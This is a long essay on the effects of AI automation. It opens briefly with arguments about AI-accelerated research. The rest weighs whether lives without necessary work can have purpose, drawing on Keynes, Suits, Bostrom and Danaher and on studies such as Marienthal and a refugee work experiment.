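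A doubled rate of progress can also fade. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and AI gives it a single boost that doubles this pace. If ideas become harder to find at the rate of β = 0.5 in the growth model and research effort does not rise again, the pace returns to its old level after about 11 months, once efficiency has quadrupled. The doubled pace lasts only if effort keeps growing, and it leads to an intelligence explosion only if better AI by itself makes effort grow fast enough.

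Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions more carefully than most who reacted to METR's findings. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, since AI is already better at it than he had thought and is improving faster. He has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion after that point only moderately. The loop has to pass through three steps:

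1. Better AI has to supply more research labour. Recent evidence makes this step look much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour has to raise total research effort, even if compute for experiments grows no faster. A doubling without faster growth in compute would rule out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, but the shortage could still appear later.
3. More effort has to produce better AI. Some of the recent progress was simply easier to make than before, for example through reinforcement learning, so he thinks this step a little stronger too.

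Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to make a larger change at the third step, because the extra progress would then have come from a smaller increase in effort. Tadepalli's argument applies to the second step. If Anthropic's research compute also grew faster when its labour did, the doubling does not show that more labour is enough without more compute, so it does not rule out the strict bottleneck view. Davidson concludes that the loop "still could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if progress never accelerated further, and he thinks society could not handle that pace.

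Measuring the index again would help distinguish between some of these explanations. The table shows what different explanations imply for the next six months, starting from the old trend of about 15 points a year. The third row uses a pace of 3 as an example.

| What happened after October 2025 | Next pace (old pace = 1) | Points gained in six months |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off boost that has since faded | 1 | 8 |
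| A jump at Mythos and a smaller lasting speed-up | 1.4 | 11 |
| A loop that is growing stronger | 3 | 23 |
| A lasting speed-up of constant size | 1.9 | 14 to 15 |

A reading near 23 would stand out, but six months of data would probably not be enough to distinguish 11 from 14, because the first estimate was uncertain even after a full year of data. Anthropic has also postponed its next large training run until January, which may lower the result, so slow progress in the spring would be poor evidence that the loop is weak. Fast progress would not prove that the loop sustains itself unless METR could again see how much research compute and how many staff the company had added, and this time published the figures.

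CSET's workshop report says new data is unlikely to settle the matter, because people who disagree about automated research start from different assumptions about how research works and can often fit the same result into either view. For example, someone who expects an explosion would see the doubling as the start of a curve that will steepen, while someone who expects bottlenecks would see it as AI taking over the easier tasks and leaving the harder ones to people. Both would predict some further gain as Claude leads more of the work. They differ on what happens once people do only a small part of it, and by Anthropic's own count, people still led about three-quarters of the work in August.

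## Whether life without necessary work can have purpose

If machines did all the necessary work and everyone shared in the proceeds, people would still have to decide what to do with their lives. The British economist John Maynard Keynes raised this problem during the Depression in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people would no longer have to struggle for a living. He suggested sharing the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, because he thought most people would be unhappy without any.

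Keynes dreaded this age because people had learned over countless generations to strive and might have to drop the habit "within a few decades". He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and saw early cases among well-off wives who no longer had to cook and clean but had found nothing they liked better. He thought most of the idle rich had "failed disastrously" at using their freedom. Neither group is a good guide to what everyone else would do. Custom kept most of those wives out of the professions. Keynes himself described the idle rich as having no "associations or duties or ties", so they may have lacked company and responsibility more than work.

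According to Project Syndicate, by the early 2010s rich countries had reached about the income Keynes forecast, but people with jobs still worked 40 hours a week on average, more than he had predicted. Hours may have stayed long partly because people want to be better off than their neighbours, a wish that, as Keynes noticed, no general rise in income can satisfy. His fear remains untested, since no whole society has yet had the leisure he described.

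In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958) argued that modern societies have come to value labour above everything else, so that even presidents and prime ministers think of their office as a job. Freedom from labour was once the privilege of a few, who had other activities that they valued more. Automation would now produce "a society of laborers without labor", people released from the only activity they have left. She exaggerated, since people in 1958 also raised children, went to church and ran clubs, but she was right that freedom is worth little to people who have nothing they want to use it for.

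### What a job provides besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things that people want from work and cannot buy with their wages: excellence, community, social recognition and the chance to contribute to society. They call work a "privileged context" for these goods, largely because it takes up so much of most people's time. They add that a basic income would make it less important to find them in a job. The loss of paid work would therefore do the most harm where people could not find these goods in their free time.

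Excellence means developing a skill and doing something well with it. This takes years of practice, and most people can put in those years only if someone pays them to. With an income and free time, they could learn the violin or study mathematics instead. Gheaus and Herzog define excellence by a person's relation to what they do, so people can still achieve it when a machine plays better. A job also provides regular feedback and a reason to continue on bad days, which people would have to find elsewhere, perhaps from a good teacher or in an orchestra.

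For Gheaus and Herzog, community comes from working towards something with people who treat one another more or less as equals. Choirs and local politics offer this too, and firms with rigid hierarchies often don't. But they quote the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who calls the workplace the most important site of cooperation among adults outside the family. People tend to choose clubs whose members resemble them, while an employer brings together people who would not otherwise have met. Without jobs, people would probably still find company in their free time, but they would mix less with people unlike themselves.

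Recognition depends on what a society admires, which can change. Volunteer lifeboat crews already receive a lot of recognition without pay. But people admire them because they save lives, so some recognition depends on being useful. The philosopher Michael Sandel calls the recognition of what a person contributes "contributive justice". In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, he blames much populist anger on a sense that prestige goes to those who manage money rather than those who produce valuable goods.

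Contribution doesn't require a wage either. Parents and volunteers contribute without one, and Gheaus and Herzog suggest that some well-paid financiers before 2008 contributed little or did harm. But contribution does require that other people lack something one's effort can supply, and they wouldn't if machines supplied everything. Contribution is therefore the good most at risk from automation itself, whatever happens to wages. *Good Work*, a philosophy paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, argues that most people want to realise themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. This suggests that losing the chance to contribute would also threaten self-realisation. The argument is plausible for a nurse, but less so for a chess player, whose skill never met anyone's need.

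### Obstacles that people choose

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that chess players and others like them had already found how to live with purpose without necessary work. His dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) imagines a utopia without scarcity of any kind and concludes that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity left. In a game, players pursue a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept the rules because these make the game possible. For example, a golfer could get the ball to the hole more easily by carrying it, but the rules forbid this. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, Suits remarks that outside games it would be irrational to put unnecessary obstacles in one's own way. He argues that people need some effort to make life worth living, that utopia would require none, and that games make effort part of something worth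 doing for its own sake.

Erspamer and Ridge (2021) point out in *Are there really games in Utopia?* that Suits contradicts himself. He defines inefficiency as using more of a limited resource than the goal requires, and he holds that players of a game must use inefficient means. In his utopia nothing is limited, so no way of getting a golf ball into a hole is less efficient than another, and nobody there could play golf. Suits answered a similar worry by saying that games create their own scarcity, as when a card game allows only 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that these limits apply only within the rules, where there is no more efficient way to win, and that there is still no scarcity outside them.

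They suggest adopting the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version of the definition, which replaces inefficiency with difficulty. In this version, people play because the rules make something hard and they value the challenge. This fits the world people might live in better than Suits's definition does, because a hole in one remains hard for a person even if a machine could manage it every time. Suits also argued that art, love and friendship would disappear along with scarcity. That is hard to believe of friendship, because friends don't stop caring about each other once they both have everything they need. People without jobs would therefore have friendship as well as games.

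John Danaher, a legal scholar in Ireland, would welcome the end of work, provided that everyone shares fairly in the wealth machines produce. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) accepts that many people enjoy their jobs but argues that the system of employment is bad for most workers and getting worse. Employers have arbitrary power over staff, jobs are insecure, pay is very unequal, and the need to stay employable takes over people's free time. Nobody can fix this alone, because each person still has good reason to take a job. Shorter hours or stronger rights at work could address many of these problems, so his case also depends on life without work being better.

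Danaher finds it paradoxical that machines able to do all the unpleasant jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. His book *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) includes this among five threats that automation poses to human flourishing, along with machines that manipulate people or turn them into passive recipients of well-being. He thinks the technology to enhance people until they can keep up with machines may never arrive, and that if it did, it might pull people back into employment. He prefers that people withdraw into games, crafts, family and friendship. For example, a furniture maker who doesn't have to sell anything can take as long as necessary to make a table well.

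Danaher adds to Suits's definition of a game the condition that it serves no higher purpose, and critics of a life of games object to this lack of purpose. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), he sums up their worry that in such a utopia "nothing of value hinges on success". He replies, correctly, that the skills, friendships and disappointments in a game are real. But a climber and a mountain rescuer on the same rock face may need the same skill and take the same risk, yet have different reasons to go on. If the rescuer gives up, someone dies, so she has a reason to continue whether she feels like it or not. The climber can take up sailing instead, so he has a reason to continue only as long as he cares about climbing.

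Players can partly make up for this by relying on one another. A goalkeeper has a real obligation to turn up, even though the match is unimportant, because staying at home would let down ten teammates. This obligation is still weaker than the rescuer's, because the whole team could agree to stop playing and nobody would be worse off.

Danaher also argues that people may have a duty to let machines take over some tasks. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving. Similarly, nobody should want a disease to persist so that doctors have something to cure. This is a good reason to hand over such tasks, even at some loss to the people who found their purpose in them, but it does not give those people another purpose.

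### When effort has no practical use

Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which people lose their jobs, and "deep redundancy", in which machines could outdo them at almost anything. A retired person today is redundant only in the first sense, because she still has to exercise to stay healthy and study to learn Italian. In a deep utopia, tiny machines could keep her fit while she slept, and an AI could write Italian into her brain.

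Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy has a fairly simple remedy, a "leisure culture" that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to remedy because, according to Arena Magazine's account of the book, many activities that people think they value for their own sake turn out to be partly useful. Parenting is one example, and The Independent quotes his suggestion that you might one day be "slightly harming your child" by not leaving the job to a machine.

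Bostrom is still optimistic. Such lives could contain intense pleasure and great beauty, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in a deep utopia could do. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much of one kind of value makes up for the loss of another.

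Bostrom's answer suits some people much better than others. Someone who lives for music could have a better life than anyone has today, but a person who became a nurse to help others would have to want something different. Agatonović (2025), a philosopher responding to Bostrom's book, discusses the related concern that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is less worried. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and few people mind. He enjoys cycling up mountains although others are much faster, and he thinks people could still spend years on a very difficult project for its own sake. He expects meaning to come mostly from relationships. He also imagines hunter-gatherers mistakenly judging our lives pointless because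 we don't hunt.

This argument is convincing about excellence, but being second best is different from being unnecessary. The world's best dentist can treat only a few thousand people, so every town needs an ordinary one. An AI dentist could run as many copies as the available chips and robots allowed, and patients would then no longer depend on the town's ordinary dentist. Amodei mentions that people today can contribute through comparative advantage without being the best, but he expects this to stop eventually. The hunter-gatherers in his comparison lost one necessary activity, but their descendants had others, such as farming.

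### Whether particular people would still need each other

Relationships may still provide some of what people now get from contributing. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to deep redundancy, such as a child's drawing for its parents. A machine could draw a better picture, but the parents want this one because their child drew it. Much of what people do for each other is like this. A man in hospital may still want his brother to visit, however much better a robot's care is.

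Parenting is harder because it combines a service with a relationship. If a machine were better at soothing and teaching a baby, parents who did these things themselves would harm the child as far as the service goes. But children come to love particular people largely because those people soothed and taught them. Parents who left all of it to a machine might later find that their child did not especially want them. Families would therefore sometimes have to choose the worse service for the sake of the relationship, as most parents already do when they bake a birthday cake that a bakery could make better.

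Particular people can still need us even when machines are very capable, though we could easily lose this for the sake of convenience. AI may also compete for relationships. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that many people find it easier to discuss their personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and he worries that many could become addicted to these conversations. A job now gives even a lonely person colleagues who notice when he is missing. Someone without close family or friends would lose this and gain little from a world in which meaning depends on relationships.

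### Losing influence along with usefulness

This section has so far assumed that everyone has a secure income and some say in how society is run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, so people who are no longer useful may gradually lose their influence too, even without any AI seizing power. A government that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to give them some of what they want. Amodei shares this concern, writing that democracy ultimately depends on the population being necessary to the economy, and that its "implicit social contract" may fail if that stops being true.

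The argument is a problem especially for Danaher. He hopes that people without jobs would give more time to politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. But those classes owned the land and other people's labour, and people who live on payments from the owners of machines would be in a much weaker position. Danaher also believes that someone who doesn't need a job is harder to manipulate, but whoever pays the income could attach conditions to it. A population that had withdrawn into games might not notice those conditions changing.

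People can have influence without being useful. In many democracies, pensioners vote in large numbers and politicians are careful not to offend them. But pensioners live among a majority of workers who expect to grow old and want the same pension, and that majority would not exist if nobody worked. People might still keep their influence through the vote, the courts and ownership of the machines. They would be in a better position to insist on these while employers and governments still needed them.

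### A century or eight years

Keynes was confident that the change would come "gradually, not as a catastrophe". An eightfold rise in living standards over a century requires growth of about 2.1% a year. At the 30% a year that economists call explosive, the same rise would take eight years. If people used the gains to cut the working week from 40 hours to 15, the week would shrink by a quarter of an hour each year in the first case and by about three hours each year in the second.

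A slow transition also spares most people from having to change. In a workforce spread evenly over 40-year careers, a fortieth of the workers retire every year. If all paid work disappeared over 40 years, retirement alone could account for the decline, as long as nobody new started working. If it disappeared over eight years, four-fifths of the workers would lose their occupation before retirement, having built their skills, friendships and reputation around it. Arendt's phrase describes these people better than it describes children who grow up expecting something else.

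Even a gradual transition would harm young people by keeping them out of jobs. They would grow up while most adults still worked and judged one another by their jobs, so they would miss the recognition that work brings without having a leisure culture to replace it. The lower employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI may be an early sign of this.

Speed also determines how long people have between Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy, the loss of jobs and the loss of other useful effort. If jobs went first and other useful effort lasted for several generations, people could learn to live without employment while they still had children to teach and neighbours to help. A software explosion followed quickly by capable robots might leave only a few years between the two. Amodei, who imagines most of the benefits arriving within five to ten years, considers that pace "probably close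 to the limits" of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He calls human purpose "a matter of attitude" and says society has to break the link between economic value and self-worth. Parents usually pass such attitudes on to their children, which takes longer than ten years.

A loss of influence may be more dangerous if it is gradual. People would probably protest if most of them lost their jobs in the same few years, while they still had some power to disrupt the economy. But they might accept a decline over 50 years without ever finding a good moment to object.

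## What happens to people who lose or no longer need work

Nobody has yet observed a society that can do without its members' work. Researchers have instead studied people who lost their jobs, people who received money whether or not they worked, and people who found work after a long time without it. One of the oldest studies is still among the most useful because it examined a community where most people lost their work at once.

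### Marienthal after the factory closed

Marienthal, an Austrian village about twenty miles from Vienna, had grown up around a textile mill that closed in 1929. A team from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study* (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria). Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that the team collected 62 life histories, records on 478 families and time sheets from 80 people.

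*Marienthal*, a short 1933 book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reported the results. Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments. People had far more free time than before but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them and had just acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60%, despite a special low price for the unemployed. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the athletic club about half, though both had cut their fees to almost nothing. The cremation society grew, because membership spared a family the cost of a funeral.

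The men lost track of time, and 88 out of 100 wore no watch. When Jahoda and colleagues asked them to record what they did each hour, many could remember only getting up, eating and going to bed. One man accounted for an hour of his morning with "In the meantime midday comes around." From a hidden window, the researchers counted how often people stopped on the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, but only a sixth of the women did. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had to cook, wash and mend clothes on a much smaller budget. Their days kept a structure because other people depended on this work. Many still wanted to return to the factory, and some said that money was not the only reason.

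The study can't show how much of this came from losing work, because household income also fell to about a quarter of its former level. Jahoda and colleagues judged 23% of families unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken, and the families that coped best had the most money. The relief system also discouraged activity, since anyone caught doing casual work could lose their payments for a long time. At least sixty people had emigrated, most of them under forty, so the team may have missed some of the most energetic residents. The decline was also uneven, as the theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people feared they would starve, and ten in 1930.

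Jahoda later generalised these observations into an account of what employment provides besides income. In a 1982 passage that Kasy and Lehner (2025) quote in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, she lists five needs: a structure for the day, contact with a wider circle of people, a part in a shared purpose, a recognised place in society, and regular activity. Three of these resemble the goods of work that Gheaus and Herzog describe. The other two, structure and activity, differ because few people take a job to get them. One man in Marienthal became aware of them only after losing his job: "I used to have less time to myself but do more for myself."

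### The average effect of unemployment

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. The average unemployed person was about half a standard deviation more distressed than the average employed person, which is more distressed than about 70% of employed people if distress follows a bell curve. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The studies that followed people over time suggest that unemployment itself causes distress. People with poor mental health are also more likely to lose a job and less likely to find one, but Paul and Moser found this effect to be weak.

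Most unemployed people therefore had no such problems, even though losing a job usually means losing income as well. The harm was greater for men and manual workers, and in countries with unequal incomes or weak support for the unemployed. This suggests that secure incomes would prevent some of the harm. However, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), an earlier review of 104 studies, found that the size of unemployment benefits made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health.

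The same review found that the local unemployment rate made no difference to how much unemployment hurt people. If they suffered mainly from shame at being out of step with their neighbours, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. The finding therefore counts against shame as the main cause, but only at ordinary unemployment rates, where most people who want a job still have one. Data from a place with 15% unemployment are weak evidence about a society in which nobody works.

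Job loss can also harm people other than the worker. Picchio (2023), in *Unemployment and health*, cites a study in which the partners of laid-off workers suffered almost as much as the workers did. The partners had not lost the routine or status of that job, so worry about money or living with an unhappy person probably explains much of the effect. Another study in the review attributes most of the loss of life satisfaction to causes other than money, and two found no damage to health.

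### Money without work, and work at the same income

Lottery winners are in the opposite position, because they gain money and can keep their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that winners in Sweden earned only modestly less from work afterwards, though the fall began at once and lasted. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the gain was fading, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Depending less on a wage evidently did these people no harm, but most of them kept working, so the results don't show how they would have managed without a job.

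*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh that tested what work adds beyond income. For eight weeks, one group received about $5.30 a week for answering a short survey. A second group earned the same amount by recording what their neighbours were doing, four times a day on about three days a week. A control group received $0.60 a week for the survey.

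Work raised wellbeing by 0.21 on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. In another trial in the camps, a year of weekly counselling reduced depression among refugee mothers by less than the job did. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those would have chosen this over an easier activity that paid about $2.50.

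The job took only about seven and a half hours a week, half the working week that Keynes proposed. If that is enough, a society could share out a small amount of work and keep much of the benefit. But the refugees in the experiment had few other ways to spend their time. They could not legally take a job in Bangladesh or move around freely, and the experiment admitted only people who were willing to work. Someone with money, friends and a choice of hobbies might gain much less from a job counting what their neighbours do.

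Hussam and colleagues also examined why work helped. Workers felt more valuable to their families than the cash group did, although the cash group brought home just as much money. The researchers found little sign that social contact or the purpose of the survey mattered, which fits Jahoda's account poorly. However, they had not designed the experiment to test these explanations separately. If people felt valuable because they had earned something their families needed, the benefit might disappear once machines provided for everyone.

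OpenResearch, a research organisation, gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced work by only one to two hours a week, and that recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The trial doesn't show whether people would use their time well if they stopped working altogether, because recipients cut their hours so little and knew the payments would end.

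### A guaranteed job in the same place

Ninety years after the first study, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Participants restored furniture, looked after gardens, helped elderly residents or took subsidised jobs with private employers. Nobody turned down an offer, although they could have done so and kept their benefits.

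Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. They compared the two groups in February 2021, while the later group was still waiting for jobs. The table shows the results on a scale based on Jahoda's five needs, with a sixth item for money. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the probability of seeing at least as large an improvement if the programme had no effect.

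| Item | Early group | Waiting group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structure for the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |

All six scores are higher in the early group, but only the first two differences are clear, and only 43 people answered these questions. Financial strain improved the most, accounting for about 31% of the improvement in the average score, as participants' income rose by €392 a month, from €888. Because participants gained work and income together, the programme supports Jahoda's account less directly than the experiment with refugees supports the value of work. The benefits can last. A year later, participants still scored 0.65 on average, compared with 0.52 for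 similar people in other towns. The programme had no clear effect on anxiety or depression in either year.

Some of the gain in status may have come before people started work. In February 2021, people who had just begun training and knew that a job would follow rated their social status at 0.61, against 0.50 in the other towns. The comparison is rough, because only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, but it suggests that part of what people value in a job is no longer counting as unemployed.

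### Working hours and retirement

Most people still work far more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted, although incomes rose roughly as he expected. If hourly pay has quadrupled, someone who cut their week from 40 hours to 15 would still earn 50% more than before the rise. Many people could therefore have worked Keynes's hours and still had a higher standard of living than their grandparents. They may have preferred more income, as lottery winners suggest by only slightly reducing their work, or their employers may not have offered such short hours. Weekly hours also leave out the many years people now spend in education and retirement.

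Retired people are the largest group not expected to work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a German survey that follows the same people for years. It found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. The paper attributes this to a change in the standard by which they judged themselves, since society no longer expected them to have a job.

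### What would carry over to a society without necessary work

In most of these studies, people without jobs lived among others who worked, so losing work also meant losing standing. Marienthal and the refugee camps are partial exceptions. Few of the refugees had worked in the previous month, yet work still improved their wellbeing. People can therefore miss work even when most of those around them don't have it. But the people in both places had grown up expecting to earn a living, and all of them were poor.

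If everyone received a secure share of what machines produced, people without work would not suffer the harm that poverty does to the unemployed today. Much of the stigma of not working would probably fade too, as it does at retirement, though perhaps only once the generation that had judged itself by its jobs was gone. Retirement is a better guide than unemployment to how people might feel once nobody expected them to work, but it is a poor guide to whole lives without work, because most retired people can look back on decades of work and had time to prepare.

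The loss of structure is more likely to carry over, since neither money nor respect gives people a daily routine. The women of Marienthal kept their routine because the housework had to be done, but machines able to do all necessary work would do the housework too. People would need other fixed commitments, such as classes, teams or the care of relatives. The problem may be worst for the young, who would never have had a working routine. When Jahoda and colleagues held an essay competition on the future, the apprentices described particular careers, while the young people without work wrote about socialism or world revolution and had no plans of their own. There were only fifteen entries, but they suggest that young people shut out of entry-level jobs may lack plans for their own future as well as wages.

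It is least certain whether jobs created for people's benefit would still help if everyone knew that machines could do them better. The refugees heard that aid organisations would use their records, and the Austrian participants mended furniture for neighbours, so both had reason to think their work was useful. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving people identical work at the same pay and telling only some of them that a machine would redo it. If everyone benefited equally, structure and activity would be enough, and a society could provide them even if it needed no one's labour. If only those who believed their work was useful benefited, created jobs would not replace necessary ones.
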